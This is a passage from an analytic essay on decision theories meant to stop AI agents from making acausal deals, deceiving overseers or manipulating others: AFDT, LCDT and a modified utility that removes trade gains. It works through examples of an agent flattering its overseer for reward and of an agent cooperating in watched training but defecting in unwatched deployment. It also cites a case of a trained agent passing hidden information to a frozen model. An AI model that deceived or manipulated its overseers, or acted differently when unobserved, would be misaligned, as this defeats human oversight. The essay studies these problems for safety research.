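AFDT works by reasoning from something untrue, because the agent supposes that others respond to its default when an accurate predictor responds to its real choice. Armstrong calls this an incorrect view of reality. He notes that an AFDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against its own copy whatever its default is. The default changes only what the agent expects to get. The table applies the rule to three problems from earlier, with the hitchhiker's payoffs taken from *Operationalizing FDT*, where rescue is worth 1,000 and payment costs 1:

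| Problem | Default | What the agent does | What it expects | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | Takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Clippy against a copy | Cooperate | Defects | 11 | 1 |
| Clippy against a copy | Defect | Defects | 1 | 1 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay | Won't pay | 1,000 | 0 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Don't pay | Won't pay | 0 | 0 |

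A cooperative default gains nothing and leaves the agent far too optimistic about its payoff. For example, the agent could pay $500,000 to play Newcomb's game and lose $499,000 overall. In these problems, the sensible default is the refusal the agent would have chosen anyway.

Other games have no safe default. The agent's best reply to b is r₁(b), and the partner's best reply to a is r₂(a). The agent assumes that the partner plays r₂(a∅), so it plays r₁(r₂(a∅)). A partner that can follow this reasoning plays r₂(r₁(r₂(a∅))). The extra steps cancel out in the two-message game but not in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If the agent wants a match and its default is heads, it assumes that the opponent will show tails, so it shows tails. An opponent that works this out shows heads and wins. AFDT always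 plays the opposite of its default in this game, so anyone who knows the default can beat it every time. Armstrong accepts this weakness in return for refusing all offers and making others adjust to you.

The same mismatch weakens AFDT against some threats. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes an extortionist who can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, far less than the data is worth. Attacking a company that refuses to pay costs the extortionist money and brings bad publicity, so it attacks only if it predicts payment. A CDT company pays, while an FDT company refuses and the extortionist usually leaves it alone. A company that uses AFDT with "refuse" as its default supposes that the extortionist foresees a refusal and doesn't attack. It must still decide what to do if it gets a ransom note. As long as there is any chance of an attack by mistake, paying $100 is causally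 better than losing the data, so the company plans to pay. An extortionist that predicts this real plan will attack. The company ends up willing to pay in this example because AFDT, as Armstrong says, treats any extortion or trade as if it weren't happening.

The stag hunt poses a different problem for AFDT. Two hunters can catch a stag if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone, and half a stag is better than a hare. An AFDT agent hunting with its own copy assumes that the copy takes the default action, so it hunts stag if the default is stag and hare if the default is hare. Assuming the default makes the default the best choice, and Armstrong says the same of most coordination games.

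The two-message game is also a coordination game, in which the agents jointly prefer y. AFDT refuses that deal for the same reason that two AFDT hunters with the wrong default hunt hares instead of a stag. It can't tell a harmful agreement from a useful one, so the designers have to distinguish them when they set the default. They can do this for one known game, but an agent that will meet many unfamiliar games needs a default for each, and a single rule such as "do nothing" will sometimes prevent harmless cooperation. Armstrong doesn't recommend AFDT for an aligned agent in general, and adds that an AFDT agent would try to design a successor that wasn't AFDT.

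### Deals that AFDT doesn't cover

AFDT refuses only deals that depend on prediction. Some Oracles choose from a short list of answers and care about the world in which people read their answers. If one such Oracle answers first and another sees that answer before giving its own, the first can cause the second to cooperate. Each contributes because of its answer's ordinary effects, which the second step of AFDT allows. A chain of many such Oracles, each adding one small answer, can reach an outcome that none could have reached alone. Armstrong concludes that a more exotic decision theory doesn't help here, although AFDT works again if the Oracles all answer at the same time. The Oracles in the two-message game avoid this problem because they don't care about worlds where people read their messages.

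### A partner that feigns inevitability

Suppose the partner in the two-message game sends y no matter what, or sends y whenever it predicts the default. Setting the agent's output to a blank then doesn't change the partner's message. The agent sees that it can't influence the y, compares 0.005 with 0.99, and sends y. Any partner that wants the deal has a motive to appear to behave this way. Armstrong's examples are hostage-takers who insist that they will kill the hostages and governments that insist they never negotiate. Each side presents its own choice as a fact that the other has to work around.

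Sending y in reply to a blank would earn the partner 0, when it could have had 0.5. Armstrong thinks a partner that seems determined to do this is probably trying to influence the agent, so the agent should assume that the partner would really have sent x. But some partners aren't bluffing, because an ancestor could have built them to send only y in order to force the deal. Armstrong thinks the agent should then ask what the *ancestor* would have done if it had expected the default. The ancestor would have had no reason to build such a partner.

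The formula gives this answer only if the agent's model includes the ancestor and the ancestor's prediction of the agent, and only if the agent sets aside what it already knows. If it has read the partner's code and treats the code as settled, changing the ancestor's prediction makes no difference, because the existing partner still sends y. So an AFDT agent has to reason partly as UDT does, as if it hadn't yet seen the evidence, and it needs a way to decide which evidence to treat this way. If it disregards too much, it will ignore facts about the world that no one arranged to influence it.

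The agent may not always be able to tell these cases apart. A partner might send y because of a fault, or because its designers rewarded it badly, rather than as part of a deal. The agent's best reply is still y. AFDT meets its definition because no trade has taken place, but the people reading the messages get the same result as if the two had colluded. To prevent that, the designers would have to forbid y itself or stop rewarding it.

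Finding the places where somebody runs or predicts the agent's algorithm is similarly difficult. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* offers a practical test, which counts two processes as equivalent if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one turns it into the other. By this test, a calculator that reverses the sign of every answer is equivalent to an ordinary calculator, and Clippy is equivalent to Stapley once "staples" and "paperclips" are swapped. The evidence for equivalence can be as strong as an exact copy of the code, or as weak as two different programs agreeing on a long series of test inputs.

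The post's own agent starts from CDT's choice and acts on an equivalence only if it finds one it can profit from. If it misses one, it falls back on CDT and loses a possible gain. A missed equivalence is more serious for AFDT. If an AFDT agent doesn't notice that the partner's y depends on a prediction of its own behaviour, it leaves that y in place and the deal goes through. The agent that is supposed to refuse therefore has to detect the connection, which a partner who wants the deal can make harder to see. The post's agent couldn't replace AFDT either, because it cooperates with its own copies by design. It declines to act on an equivalence when others use predictions to extort it, but it then reverts to CDT, whose choice a committed partner can influence.

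### An agent that doesn't know which copy it is

AFDT's second step treats the agent's own act as separate from the output of its copies. An agent can't do this if it isn't sure which copy it is. It may instead ask which policy would be best for all the copies to follow, which makes even a CDT agent behave somewhat like an FDT agent. Armstrong therefore requires the designers to specify the agent's position before it chooses. He thinks this shouldn't be too hard for an Oracle, which would have to accept that it is the Oracle in this box, at this time, answering this question, and act accordingly even if that is false. A version of AFDT based on UDT would need the same information from the start, so "updateless" would, he notes, be the wrong name for it.

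A commenter asked how anyone could do this with an Oracle trained by supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. A distant superintelligence might be simulating the Oracle's surroundings, and could then have generated every input the Oracle has ever received, including its training data. The commenter also asked what makes one box special if many similar boxes exist inside such simulations.

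One respondent proposed that the Oracle compare two kinds of world that fit its observations, a galaxy of stars that obey the laws of physics and a simulation inside another AI, and give the second kind a prior probability of zero. The respondent conceded that this would fail against a superintelligence able to simulate the whole reachable universe, but expected it to work against most others.

The commenter replied that this assumes the designers can choose the prior. Adding an instruction to the question wouldn't install one, because a simulated Oracle would receive the same question and instruction. In the simulation, the answer with the lowest training error might be whatever the superintelligence wanted, regardless of what the instruction said about probabilities. This seems right for systems that get their beliefs from training, since their designers don't specify the prior directly.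 AFDT needs a programmer who can fix the agent's position in advance, and supervised learning doesn't obviously give anyone that control.

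## Ignoring one's influence on other agents: LCDT

In 2021 Hubinger and Adam Shimi proposed a different "dumb" decision theory, LCDT (short for "Lonely CDT"), in the forum post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. An LCDT agent decides like a CDT agent, except that it assumes its decision has no influence on other agents or on its own later decisions.

They wanted to prevent deception. Because deception is hard to define, they looked for a broader property that would rule it out. An agent that sees no way to influence anyone has no reason to deceive anyone. They also stopped using Newcomb's problem as a test, because it didn't clearly show what abilities an agent loses by giving up deception. Readers therefore have to work out for themselves how LCDT handles most acausal deals.

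### The diagram and the cut

LCDT operates on a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that chance nodes describe the environment, decision nodes represent choices, and utility nodes represent what the agent wants. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The basic diagram covers one agent's decisions, but *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes a version for several agents who respond to one another. LCDT needs something like this version because it treats other agents' decisions differently from everything else.

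The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the diagram and mark every node that is an agent's decision, including the agent's own future decisions.
2. Follow every path from the present decision to another decision node, and cut the last arrow on it.
3. Work out how each severed decision would turn out if the agent's act came from a fixed prior over its own acts.
4. Choose the act with the best causal effects in the altered diagram.

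Cutting the last arrow doesn't change the agent's other beliefs about its effects. If it puts a note on a table, it still believes the note is there, but it doesn't believe the note will change what a reader does.

Suppose there is one other agent, which does b with probability P(b | a) after seeing act a. If π is the prior, step 3 gives

P*(b) = sum over acts a′ of π(a′) × P(b | a′)

and step 4 maximises

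EU(a) = sum over b of P*(b) × U(a, b)

CDT uses P(b | a) where LCDT uses P*(b).

### A report to an overseer

Some invented numbers show the difference. An AI system writes a report for a human overseer, and the report can be candid or flattering. An automatic check of its accuracy gives the system 5 points for candour and 3 for flattery. The system gets another 10 if the overseer extends the project, which she does with probability 0.2 after a candid report and 0.9 after a flattering one. The LCDT row assumes a prior that gives each report even odds, so the probability of an extension is 0.55 either way:

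| | Candid report | Flattering report |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 5 + 2 = 7 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| LCDT | 5 + 5.5 = 10.5 | 3 + 5.5 = 8.5 |

Only the CDT agent flatters the overseer. The LCDT agent overestimates its reward, since a candid report will actually earn it 7 on average. Here the prior doesn't affect the choice, because a different prior would raise or lower both totals equally.

One test in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* involves an agent that goes through training stages, which an overseer watches, and then deployment stages, which nobody watches. The agent can't tell which stage it is in. Defecting ends the run and earns 1 in training or 4 in deployment, while cooperating moves the agent to the next stage. An agent that always cooperates earns nothing. With one stage of each kind, defecting with probability d earns d + 4d(1 − d) on average, which is highest when d is 5/8. (The post gives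 1/3, which is the answer to the original puzzle, where the payoffs are different.) So the best policy is to cooperate some of the time in the hope of reaching deployment. An LCDT agent thinks its action makes no difference in training and that defecting is better in deployment, so it always defects. Hubinger and Shimi want this result because the developers will see the agent defect in training.

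### Which deals the cut blocks

No causal path leads from Clippy's decision to Stapley's, so LCDT has no link to cut and defects as CDT does. The same is true of the button game, where the predecessor has already acted. LCDT therefore protects no better than CDT against a purely acausal offer, and it is equally vulnerable to commitments. If the partner in the two-message game has committed to the deal message, an LCDT agent joins the deal that AFDT would refuse.

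An LCDT agent's disregard for its influence on other agents matters when part of a deal is causal. If an extortionist can see whether Clippy pays, Clippy will pay if it uses CDT. If it uses LCDT, it believes that paying can't change what the extortionist does, so it keeps its resources. AFDT permits deals among Oracles that answer one after another, but LCDT blocks them if the first Oracle would join to influence the next one's answer.

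But LCDT also blocks ordinary exchanges. An LCDT agent has no reason to repay a neighbour, or to give a shopkeeper money in the hope of getting goods. Its inventors admit that it couldn't even ask a human to open a door.

A partner can also get around the cut by acting through something that isn't an agent. For example, an LCDT agent that won't buy from a shopkeeper will buy from a vending machine. One commenter imagined a hostile agent that runs 1,000 copies of the LCDT agent and rewards each copy for a particular act, using a simple program to check what the copy did. Because the program isn't an agent, LCDT doesn't cut the causal link from the act to the reward. If the LCDT agent thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any of the copies, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the reward is available to it. The commenter suggested giving the agent better beliefs or a different decision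 rule.

### A use for such an agent

Hubinger and Shimi think an LCDT agent could still be useful if its only goal were to imitate a good reasoning process. Their example is HCH, a hypothetical process in which a simulated human answers questions with the help of other simulated humans, who can consult others in turn. The agent earns utility for giving the answer that HCH would give. Its output has no effect on HCH's answer, so ignoring its influence on other agents doesn't make it worse at this task.

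A CDT agent would do this job equally well until it could modify itself. It might then change its internal model of HCH to always give the same answer, which would be easy to match. An LCDT agent sees no benefit in this, because it doesn't believe that modifying itself would change any later decision. LCDT ignores the agent's influence on other agents only when it makes decisions, so it can still learn an accurate model of how people respond to it.

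"LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory" also considers cutting an agent's influence at other points. An agent that keeps its influence on the next decision and cuts the links after that goes back to deception and self-modification. A symmetric version, which cuts every agent's influence on every other, can't imitate HCH because the humans in HCH rely on one another's answers.

An agent that imitates a process is only as safe as that process. In the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi acknowledged that the agent would give deceptive answers if HCH would, and he was less confident than Hubinger that HCH wouldn't. Acausal trade raises the same problem. If the humans in HCH found Hofstadter's argument convincing, they would cooperate with a distant partner, and an LCDT agent that imitated them faithfully would too.

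Joe Collman, a critic of the post, pointed out that an accurate simulation of HCH would probably contain agents. An LCDT agent would think it couldn't influence them, so it would misjudge the effect of adjusting its own simulation. Hubinger called this a real concern. He hoped the agent could imitate HCH without creating any agents, but accepted that there might be no efficient way to do this.

### False beliefs at the moment of choice

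In Collman's main objection, an LCDT agent can remark on the weather or burn a human's kite, and the human can then move the kite left, move it right, or gesticulate angrily. If the agent's prior gives burning the kite a 10% chance, then even when it considers burning the kite, it must believe there is a 90% chance that the human will be able to move it afterwards. Collman saw two ways to make sense of this. The agent could believe that burning the kite does nothing, but then it would have to believe the same of almost all its acts, since almost all of them change somebody's later options. Or it could hold contradictory beliefs, such as being 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the human is still flying it.

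Hubinger was willing to accept the contradiction because it arises only while the agent is deciding, so it doesn't affect what the agent learns. He thought an agent built to imitate HCH could tolerate it. Shimi added that the altered diagram no longer contains the information that would reveal the cut. Another commenter agreed that the calculation would still produce an answer, based on a human miming the movements of flying a kite, but warned that actions chosen this way might be ineffective or dangerous.

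An LCDT agent's choice can also depend on which causal diagram is used to describe the same world. Collman considered an agent that could delete itself to free up memory. If an arrow runs straight from deletion to free memory, deletion looks good and the agent deletes itself. If the path goes through the memory that the agent's future self will use, LCDT's cut removes the apparent gain, and the agent does not delete itself.

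Collman also expected LCDT agents to do great harm to people for tiny gains elsewhere, because they ignore any effects their actions have through other agents. Hubinger replied that LCDT is supposed to make an agent's bad goals visible, not give it good ones. An agent that wants to delete itself, he argued, will do so in training, and the developers can then correct it.

This reply is less convincing in another of Collman's examples, in which you are about to press button A or button B. The agent thinks it can't influence your choice, but it can swap the wires so that each button does what the other should. Shimi hadn't thought of this, but he expected the agent to do it openly, since it would see no point in hiding anything from people it couldn't influence. Collman agreed that the agent wouldn't try to hide the swap, but noted that if the developers train away every trick they notice, they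 will be left with the ones they don't.

### The prior and the agent's later selves

The agent's prior can affect its choice when its act and another agent's later decision both affect the same outcome. Suppose that in the overseer example an extension is worth 16 after a flattering report and still 10 after a candid one. If p is the probability of an extension under the prior, the LCDT agent compares 5 + 10p for candor with 3 + 16p for flattery. It flatters if p is above one third, which happens if its prior gives flattery more than about a 19% chance. So an agent that is already sure which report it will give chooses that report.

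Hubinger and Shimi don't say how to compute the prior. A commenter observed that they also leave open whether the prior can take earlier events into account. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) is more specific about a closely related method. In this method, designers mark parts of the world as "delicate", such as a user's political beliefs, and the agent plans as if those parts will develop as they would by default. The default must not depend on the agent's action, but it can come from a trusted policy, from a rule about how things usually change, or from assuming that nothing changes.

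In one of their tests, an agent can take a long path to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take a shortcut for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent that plans as if the person will stay put takes the long path, but it uses the shortcut if the person falls in by accident. A trusted policy could supply LCDT's prior in the same way. In the altered overseer example, a policy that is always candid makes p equal to 0.2, and the agent is candid too. However, the method doesn't prevent side effects. In a simulated recommendation system, it slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

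LCDT's prior also determines whether the agent works with its later selves. Suppose that starting a paperclip factory costs 1 and the finished factory is worth 10, but only if the agent's later self completes it. The agent thinks it can't influence that later decision, but it still starts the factory if its prior gives completion more than a 10% chance. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* calls this an acausal way for the agent to work with its future self. A commenter asked whether a prior that the agent will never act again would prevent such plans. It would, but it would also leave the agent no reason to gather information or think a problem through in stages. Shimi agreed with this account of the factory and said he didn't know where the prior should come from.

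A newer training method leaves out later rewards, so nobody has to mark the agents in a diagram. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for its current step and for an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. The paper proves that the agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. However, the agent can still gain by manipulating the overseer, which LCDT is meant to prevent. The approval also must not depend on what the step leads to. When the approval was computed by running a frozen copy of an AI model forward, the agent learned to send that model hidden information about loan applicants' nationality. The proof covers only causal incentives, so it doesn't rule out the superrational reasoning in the button game, where each agent also cares only about its own episode.

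### What counts as an agent

LCDT's guarantees disappear if nobody has marked the right nodes as agents. Hubinger and Shimi give the example of a model that represents a human as a mechanism with many parts, none of which is an agent. An LCDT agent with this model would be willing to deceive the human. A commenter imagined it reasoning that it could never influence an agent, but that it had found inputs to biological neural networks that got it what it wanted. Shimi replied that the model should record that the parts make up an agent, and should still treat the whole as beyond the LCDT agent's influence. That is the right requirement, but he didn't have a way to meet it.

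The post suggests two ways a system could recognize agents. Language models may already have a usable concept of an agent, because so much of the text they learn from relies on one. Or designers could train the system to imitate people, who tend to see agents where there are none, so that it would mark too many things as agents rather than too few. But each false mark adds to the things the system thinks it can't affect. In a coarse model, one node might represent people along with vases and conveyor belts, and marking it would make the system ignore its effect on all of them. The commenter who raised this problem thought imperfect marking would still suppress some manipulation. That seems right for people who aren't trying to look like machinery, but a partner who wants a deal has a reason to look like machinery so that the system doesn't mark it.

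*Discovering Agents* (2022) offers algorithms for finding agents in causal models, but later work gives reasons for doubt. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects to the assumption that other agents' decisions don't affect an agent's utility. In its example, two mice look for the same cheese while watching each other, and neither one's strategy makes sense without considering what each thinks the other will do. Many deals involve the same mutual dependence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) accepts that experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour, but only if the experimenter could observe everything and freely redesign the environment, and the agent behaved optimally and generalised perfectly. The paper considers these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built from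 language models.

### Where the diagram comes from

LCDT also needs a diagram to start from, and a commenter pointed out that its definition doesn't say whether designers write the diagram by hand or the system learns it. Research on causal incentives has the same gap. According to *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), that research starts from a given diagram and works out what the agent has an incentive to do.

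Capable systems may learn something close to the required diagram. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that sufficiently general agents must have learned a model of their environment, and gives an algorithm for recovering it from their behaviour. But the recovered model consists of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Some causal relations can't be identified from these, so the model may not show all the arrows that LCDT has to cut.

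Collman also worried that an LCDT agent could be little more than a wrapper around an opaque model of HCH, with all the important reasoning inside the model. Shimi thought a causal model would at least show which part represented the human. Collman wasn't sure that a learned causal model would be any easier to understand than a neural network.

If training produces the diagram, it may favour a wrong one. Suppose developers train the report-writing system on its total score. A diagram that correctly marks the overseer as an agent leads to candid reports and an average of 7 points, while one that leaves her unmarked leads to flattery and an average of 12. Training would favour the second diagram, and the system would flatter her while following LCDT exactly.

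## Changing the utility function so that deals bring no gain

AFDT and LCDT both make the agent reason from a false premise, either about what others predict or about whom it can influence. Armstrong's earlier proposal, *Acausal trade barriers* (March 2015), changes what the agent values and leaves its beliefs and decision rule alone. The agent, Clippy, no longer values all paperclips, only those that exist because it was turned on. Paperclips made by a distant partner don't count, because the partner can't tell whether Clippy ever ran and so makes the same ones either way.

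### The modified utility

Armstrong supposes that an event X turns Clippy on. X is almost certain to happen, but if it doesn't, Clippy never runs at all. Clippy's original utility, p, is the number of paperclips. He replaces it with

p′ = p − E(p | ¬X)

Here ¬X means that X didn't happen, and E(p | ¬X) is the expected number of paperclips in that case. Stapley has its own switching event Y, and its utility is likewise s′ = s − E(s | ¬Y).

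If both agents cooperate, there are ten paperclips, all of which Stapley made. Stapley would have made them even if X had failed, so E(p | ¬X) is also 10 and p′ is about 0. If both defect, there is one paperclip, which Clippy made and which wouldn't exist without it, so p′ is 1. Armstrong compares only these two outcomes because he assumes that the agents choose alike. The other two follow in the same way:

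| | Stapley cooperates | Stapley defects |
|---|---|---|
| Clippy cooperates | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Clippy defects | 11 − 10 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The two columns are identical, so Clippy no longer cares what Stapley does, and it defects no matter how strongly Stapley's choice correlates with its own. The same subtraction cancels the benefit of favours from every other agent that can't observe X, so it also covers wider arrangements in which an agent helps some strangers and receives help from others.

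Changing the utility function also works on threats, such as Stapley's threat to destroy ten paperclips unless it predicts that Clippy will sacrifice one. If Stapley can't observe X, it will destroy the ten whether or not Clippy is running. Refusing is then worth −10 − (−10) = 0, and giving in is worth −1.

### Why the subtracted term matters

Subtracting a fixed number from a utility function doesn't change any choice. If Clippy estimated E(p | ¬X) once, at 5, and subtracted that figure for both options, cooperating would have a utility of 5 and defecting −4, so Clippy would still trade. Armstrong says the subtracted term feels like a constant but isn't quite one. It is 10 when Clippy considers cooperating and 0 when it considers defecting, because Stapley's choice matches Clippy's. The agent therefore has to recalculate the term for each option.

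An FDT agent can do this easily by supposing that its decision function outputs "cooperate" and working out what follows with and without X. Stapley computes the same function in both cases. An EDT agent has more trouble, because Clippy performs no act in a world where it never ran, so "Clippy cooperates and X failed" has probability zero. The agent would have to condition on something that exists either way, such as a fact about Clippy's design. For a CDT agent the term is constant, since nothing it does can affect a world in which it never started. It makes the same choices with p′ as with p, so the modification matters only for agents that might otherwise trade.

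One commenter suspected that Armstrong should have multiplied E(p | ¬X) by the probability of ¬X. This weighting would disable the barrier. If X fails one time in a million, the weighted term is 0.00001, and cooperating is still worth almost 10.

The designers can make the probability of X as close to 1 as they like, but not exactly 1, because E(p | ¬X) would then be undefined. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes a physical version of the event, in which the signal that turns the AI on travels along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The paper uses this setup for a different purpose, to penalise an AI for making the world differ from how it would have been without the AI. An agent with p′ still wants to change the world by adding paperclips.

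### Is the result true by construction?

Another commenter, Petter, objected that the agents first get 10 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and that Armstrong then changes the payoffs to 0 and 1, so of course they stop cooperating. Anyone who writes the utility functions, he said, can make the agents do either. Armstrong replied that he hadn't removed the 10 by hand. The formula removes whatever the agent gains from acausal trade and keeps what it gains by acting directly. Petter asked whether that made the result tautologically true, and Armstrong answered that all of mathematics is tautologically true.

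Armstrong has the stronger argument, because the designer doesn't need to know what the deals are. If Stapley offered 10,000 paperclips, or if a thousand partners offered ten each, the same formula would reduce the gain to zero. A designer who edited payoffs by hand would have to foresee each offer. The formula also works in asymmetric games, since it cancels a favour of any size. But Petter's complaint does draw attention to the assumption that the partner behaves identically with and without X. The proposal depends on whether that assumption is true, because the rest is subtraction.

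### A partner that can tell

Armstrong assumes that Stapley has no way of knowing whether Clippy exists. He doesn't calculate what happens if Stapley sometimes does know, but the payoffs make it easy to work out. Suppose that when X fails, Stapley notices with probability q and makes no paperclips. If both agents cooperate, there are ten paperclips with X and 10(1 − q) on average without it, so for Clippy

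p′ = 10 − 10(1 − q) = 10q

Defecting is still worth 1. The trade therefore returns once q exceeds 0.1.

Stapley may also raise false alarms, with probability f, and withhold its favour when Clippy is in fact running. Cooperating is then worth 10(q − f), so Stapley has to be more than ten percentage points likelier to withhold when X has failed than when it hasn't. For a favour of F paperclips that costs Clippy c, the condition is

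q − f > c / F

A rich partner needs very little information. If it offers 1,000 paperclips in return for a sacrifice of one, the agent expects to gain as long as the partner is just over a tenth of a percentage point more likely to deliver when the agent makes the sacrifice than when it doesn't.

The rarity of ¬X does not protect the agent, even though it means that nearly every alarm will be false. Suppose X fails one time in a million, and Stapley's detector catches half of the failures and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. After an alarm, the probability that Clippy is missing is only about 1 in 20,000. An ordinary trader would ignore the alarm and do the favour. But a partner that understands p′ will withhold the favour after every alarm, because doing so makes cooperating worth 4.9 to Clippy. Stapley loses nothing by withholding it, since it can make a staple for itself instead.

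So the designers need an event that outsiders can neither observe nor predict. A partner with a detailed model of Clippy's world might predict a mechanical fault even if no signal from the fault could ever reach the partner, so random noise in a gas is a better choice.

They also need X and Y to be independent. Suppose one power supply runs both agents. If X fails because the power is out, Stapley is off too and makes no paperclips, so cooperating is worth 10 to Clippy even though Stapley detected nothing. A flaw in a design that both agents share has a similar effect if Clippy treats the failure of its own switch as evidence about Stapley's. Armstrong and Levinstein mention an alternative to ordinary conditional probability that would help with the shared flaw. The agent could consider only the effects of blocking the signal and ignore what a blocked signal would indicate. Blocking Clippy's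 signal has no effect on Stapley's switch. This doesn't help with a shared power supply if X is the power coming on, because turning off the power also stops Stapley.

The barrier fails against a copy in the next room, as Armstrong acknowledged in 2019. The two will interact later, and the copy may then find out whether the agent ever ran. The copy could make ten paperclips, lock them up, and release them only if it finds Clippy working. That brings q close to 1 and makes cooperating worth nearly 10. Anyone who simulates Clippy also knows whether X happened inside the simulation, and Armstrong later proposed a separate repair for that case.

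An FDT agent with p′ has some reason to be easy to detect, because it may gain a lot from a partner that can tell whether it exists and gains nothing from one that can't. It might therefore announce itself to anyone within reach.

### What counts as the agent

A commenter summarised the proposal as a change from valuing how many paperclips there are to valuing one's own positive impact on that number. Armstrong agreed, and added that his formula avoids the subtleties of defining "I". A second commenter, Transfuturist, thought the formula only replaced them with the subtleties of defining Clippy, since X in the formula is the activation of Clippy. Transfuturist allowed that X might be something like somebody pressing a button labelled "release AI", but noted that the button could fail. Armstrong said that this was roughly what he had in mind, with ¬X as the very unlikely case in which the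 button press fails to turn on the AI.

He is right that an event in a wire is easier to define than a self. But the choice of wire then decides which agents can trade, even when the formula stays the same. Suppose one button starts a thousand copies of an AI system. If the button fails, none of them runs, so each copy counts everything that all thousand do as a result of the button press. A favour from another copy keeps its full value, so the barrier doesn't prevent deals among them. If each copy instead has its own independent switch and can't observe the others' switches, it treats the other copies as unrelated agents, and the barrier does prevent deals.

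Armstrong and Levinstein expect that if the signal failed, the designers would doubt their estimate of its reliability and probably press the button again. Let r be the probability that they succeed in restarting Clippy. The restarted Clippy runs the same decision function, so if that function outputs "defect", there is one paperclip with X and, with probability r, one without it. Defecting is now worth 1 − r. Cooperating with a partner that can't detect the failure is still worth 0, so Clippy defects if r is less than 1, but it gains less by doing so.

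The chance of a restart lowers the detection threshold. If Stapley withholds its favour whenever it notices that the first signal failed, even if somebody later restarts Clippy, the trade returns once 10q exceeds 1 − r, where q is the chance that Stapley notices and r is the chance of a restart. With a 90% chance of a restart, q has to exceed only 0.01. If a restart is certain and Stapley notices nothing, every policy an FDT agent could adopt has the same results with X as without it, so its utility is zero whatever it does and it has no reason to do anything. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the designers could adapt the methods of *Acausal trade barriers* to keep the AI from taking future restarts into account, but they leave the details for elsewhere.

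### Taking credit for other agents' work

Transfuturist also worried that an agent rewarded for its own impact would replace all other paperclip makers with its own subagents, and so get credit for all the paperclips in the world. Armstrong thought his setup avoided this, because it compares the actual world with one in which nobody turned the agent on.

Suppose a factory would produce 100 paperclips without Clippy's help. If Clippy seizes it and also produces 100, then p and E(p | ¬X) are both 100, and Clippy has gained nothing. The result that Transfuturist feared would follow if Clippy instead valued the difference between the actual world and one in which it shut down *today*. It could then seize the factory, make the machines depend on it, and count all 100 paperclips as a gain. Armstrong's formula doesn't make Clippy safe, though. If Clippy could get 150 paperclips out of the factory,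 it would gain 50 by taking over, as it would with the original p.

The choice of baseline also answers Transfuturist's worry that an agent might stop caring about what happens if it dies. Transfuturist gave the example of a fictional Harry Potter who wants his parents safe whether or not he survives. An agent with p′ does care about events after its own shutdown if it can influence them, because the baseline is a world in which it never started. If it builds a machine today that makes paperclips for the next century, all of those paperclips count.

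Ordinary trade, which LCDT blocks, still works for the same reason. A shopkeeper who sells paperclips to Clippy wouldn't have handed them over if Clippy had never run, so the purchase still has value to Clippy.

Clippy could also claim credit less directly, by changing the estimate. It calculates E(p | ¬X) itself, so if it came to believe that Stapley would have made nothing without it, cooperating would look worth 10 although nothing outside Clippy had changed. Armstrong and Levinstein raise this problem for their own impact penalty, which the AI also calculates from its own probability estimates. They want the penalty defined by the estimates in the abstract, not by the output of a particular box, because somebody can always tamper with a box. They also point out that such a penalty isn't a utility function, and they regard goals of that kind as unstable. The same seems true of p′. Two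 worlds can contain the same ten paperclips, made in the same way by the same agent, and Clippy will value one at 0 and the other at 10 because of what would have happened if X had failed.

### How this differs from using CDT

The AI researcher Daniel Dewey asked in a comment when an agent that values only what happens because it exists would behave differently from one that values only what it directly causes. Armstrong answered that they would differ in acausal trade with agents who can check whether their trading partner exists. If Stapley can check whether Clippy exists, and Stapley's choice matches Clippy's, an FDT agent with p′ cooperates because a favour that depends on its existence counts in full, while a CDT agent still defects.

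They also differ in Newcomb's problem, where an FDT agent with the modified utility takes one box and a CDT agent takes both. The barrier cancels rewards that would have arrived even if nobody had turned the agent on. In that case nobody would open the boxes, so there is nothing to subtract from the million dollars. This may be why *Open Problems with Myopia* credits Armstrong's barrier with suggesting a way to meet only one of its five requirements, the one about cheating on acausal deals.

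Even there, the requirement is only loosely met. Transfuturist asked whether partners could tell an agent with p′ from one with p, since otherwise the point seemed moot. Armstrong replied that they could have a probability estimate, as in all acausal trade, which he admitted he didn't fully understand. Suppose Stapley still has its original utility and thinks there is an even chance that Clippy is an ordinary trader who will match its choice. Cooperating is worth 5 to Stapley, so it cooperates. A Clippy with p′ defects, and there are eleven paperclips, but Clippy counts only the one it made. The requirement also includes a motive to pose as a willing trader, and Clippy had none, because it doesn't want what it gained by cheating Stapley. It is Stapley that needs to know which utility function Clippy has.

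A CDT agent refuses acausal trade without any change to its goals. But Armstrong told Dewey that CDT isn't stable and that nobody is sure what a CDT agent would turn into, whereas p′ could perhaps be added to a stable decision theory. That is an advantage only if the agent also keeps p′.

### Allowing some trades and blocking others

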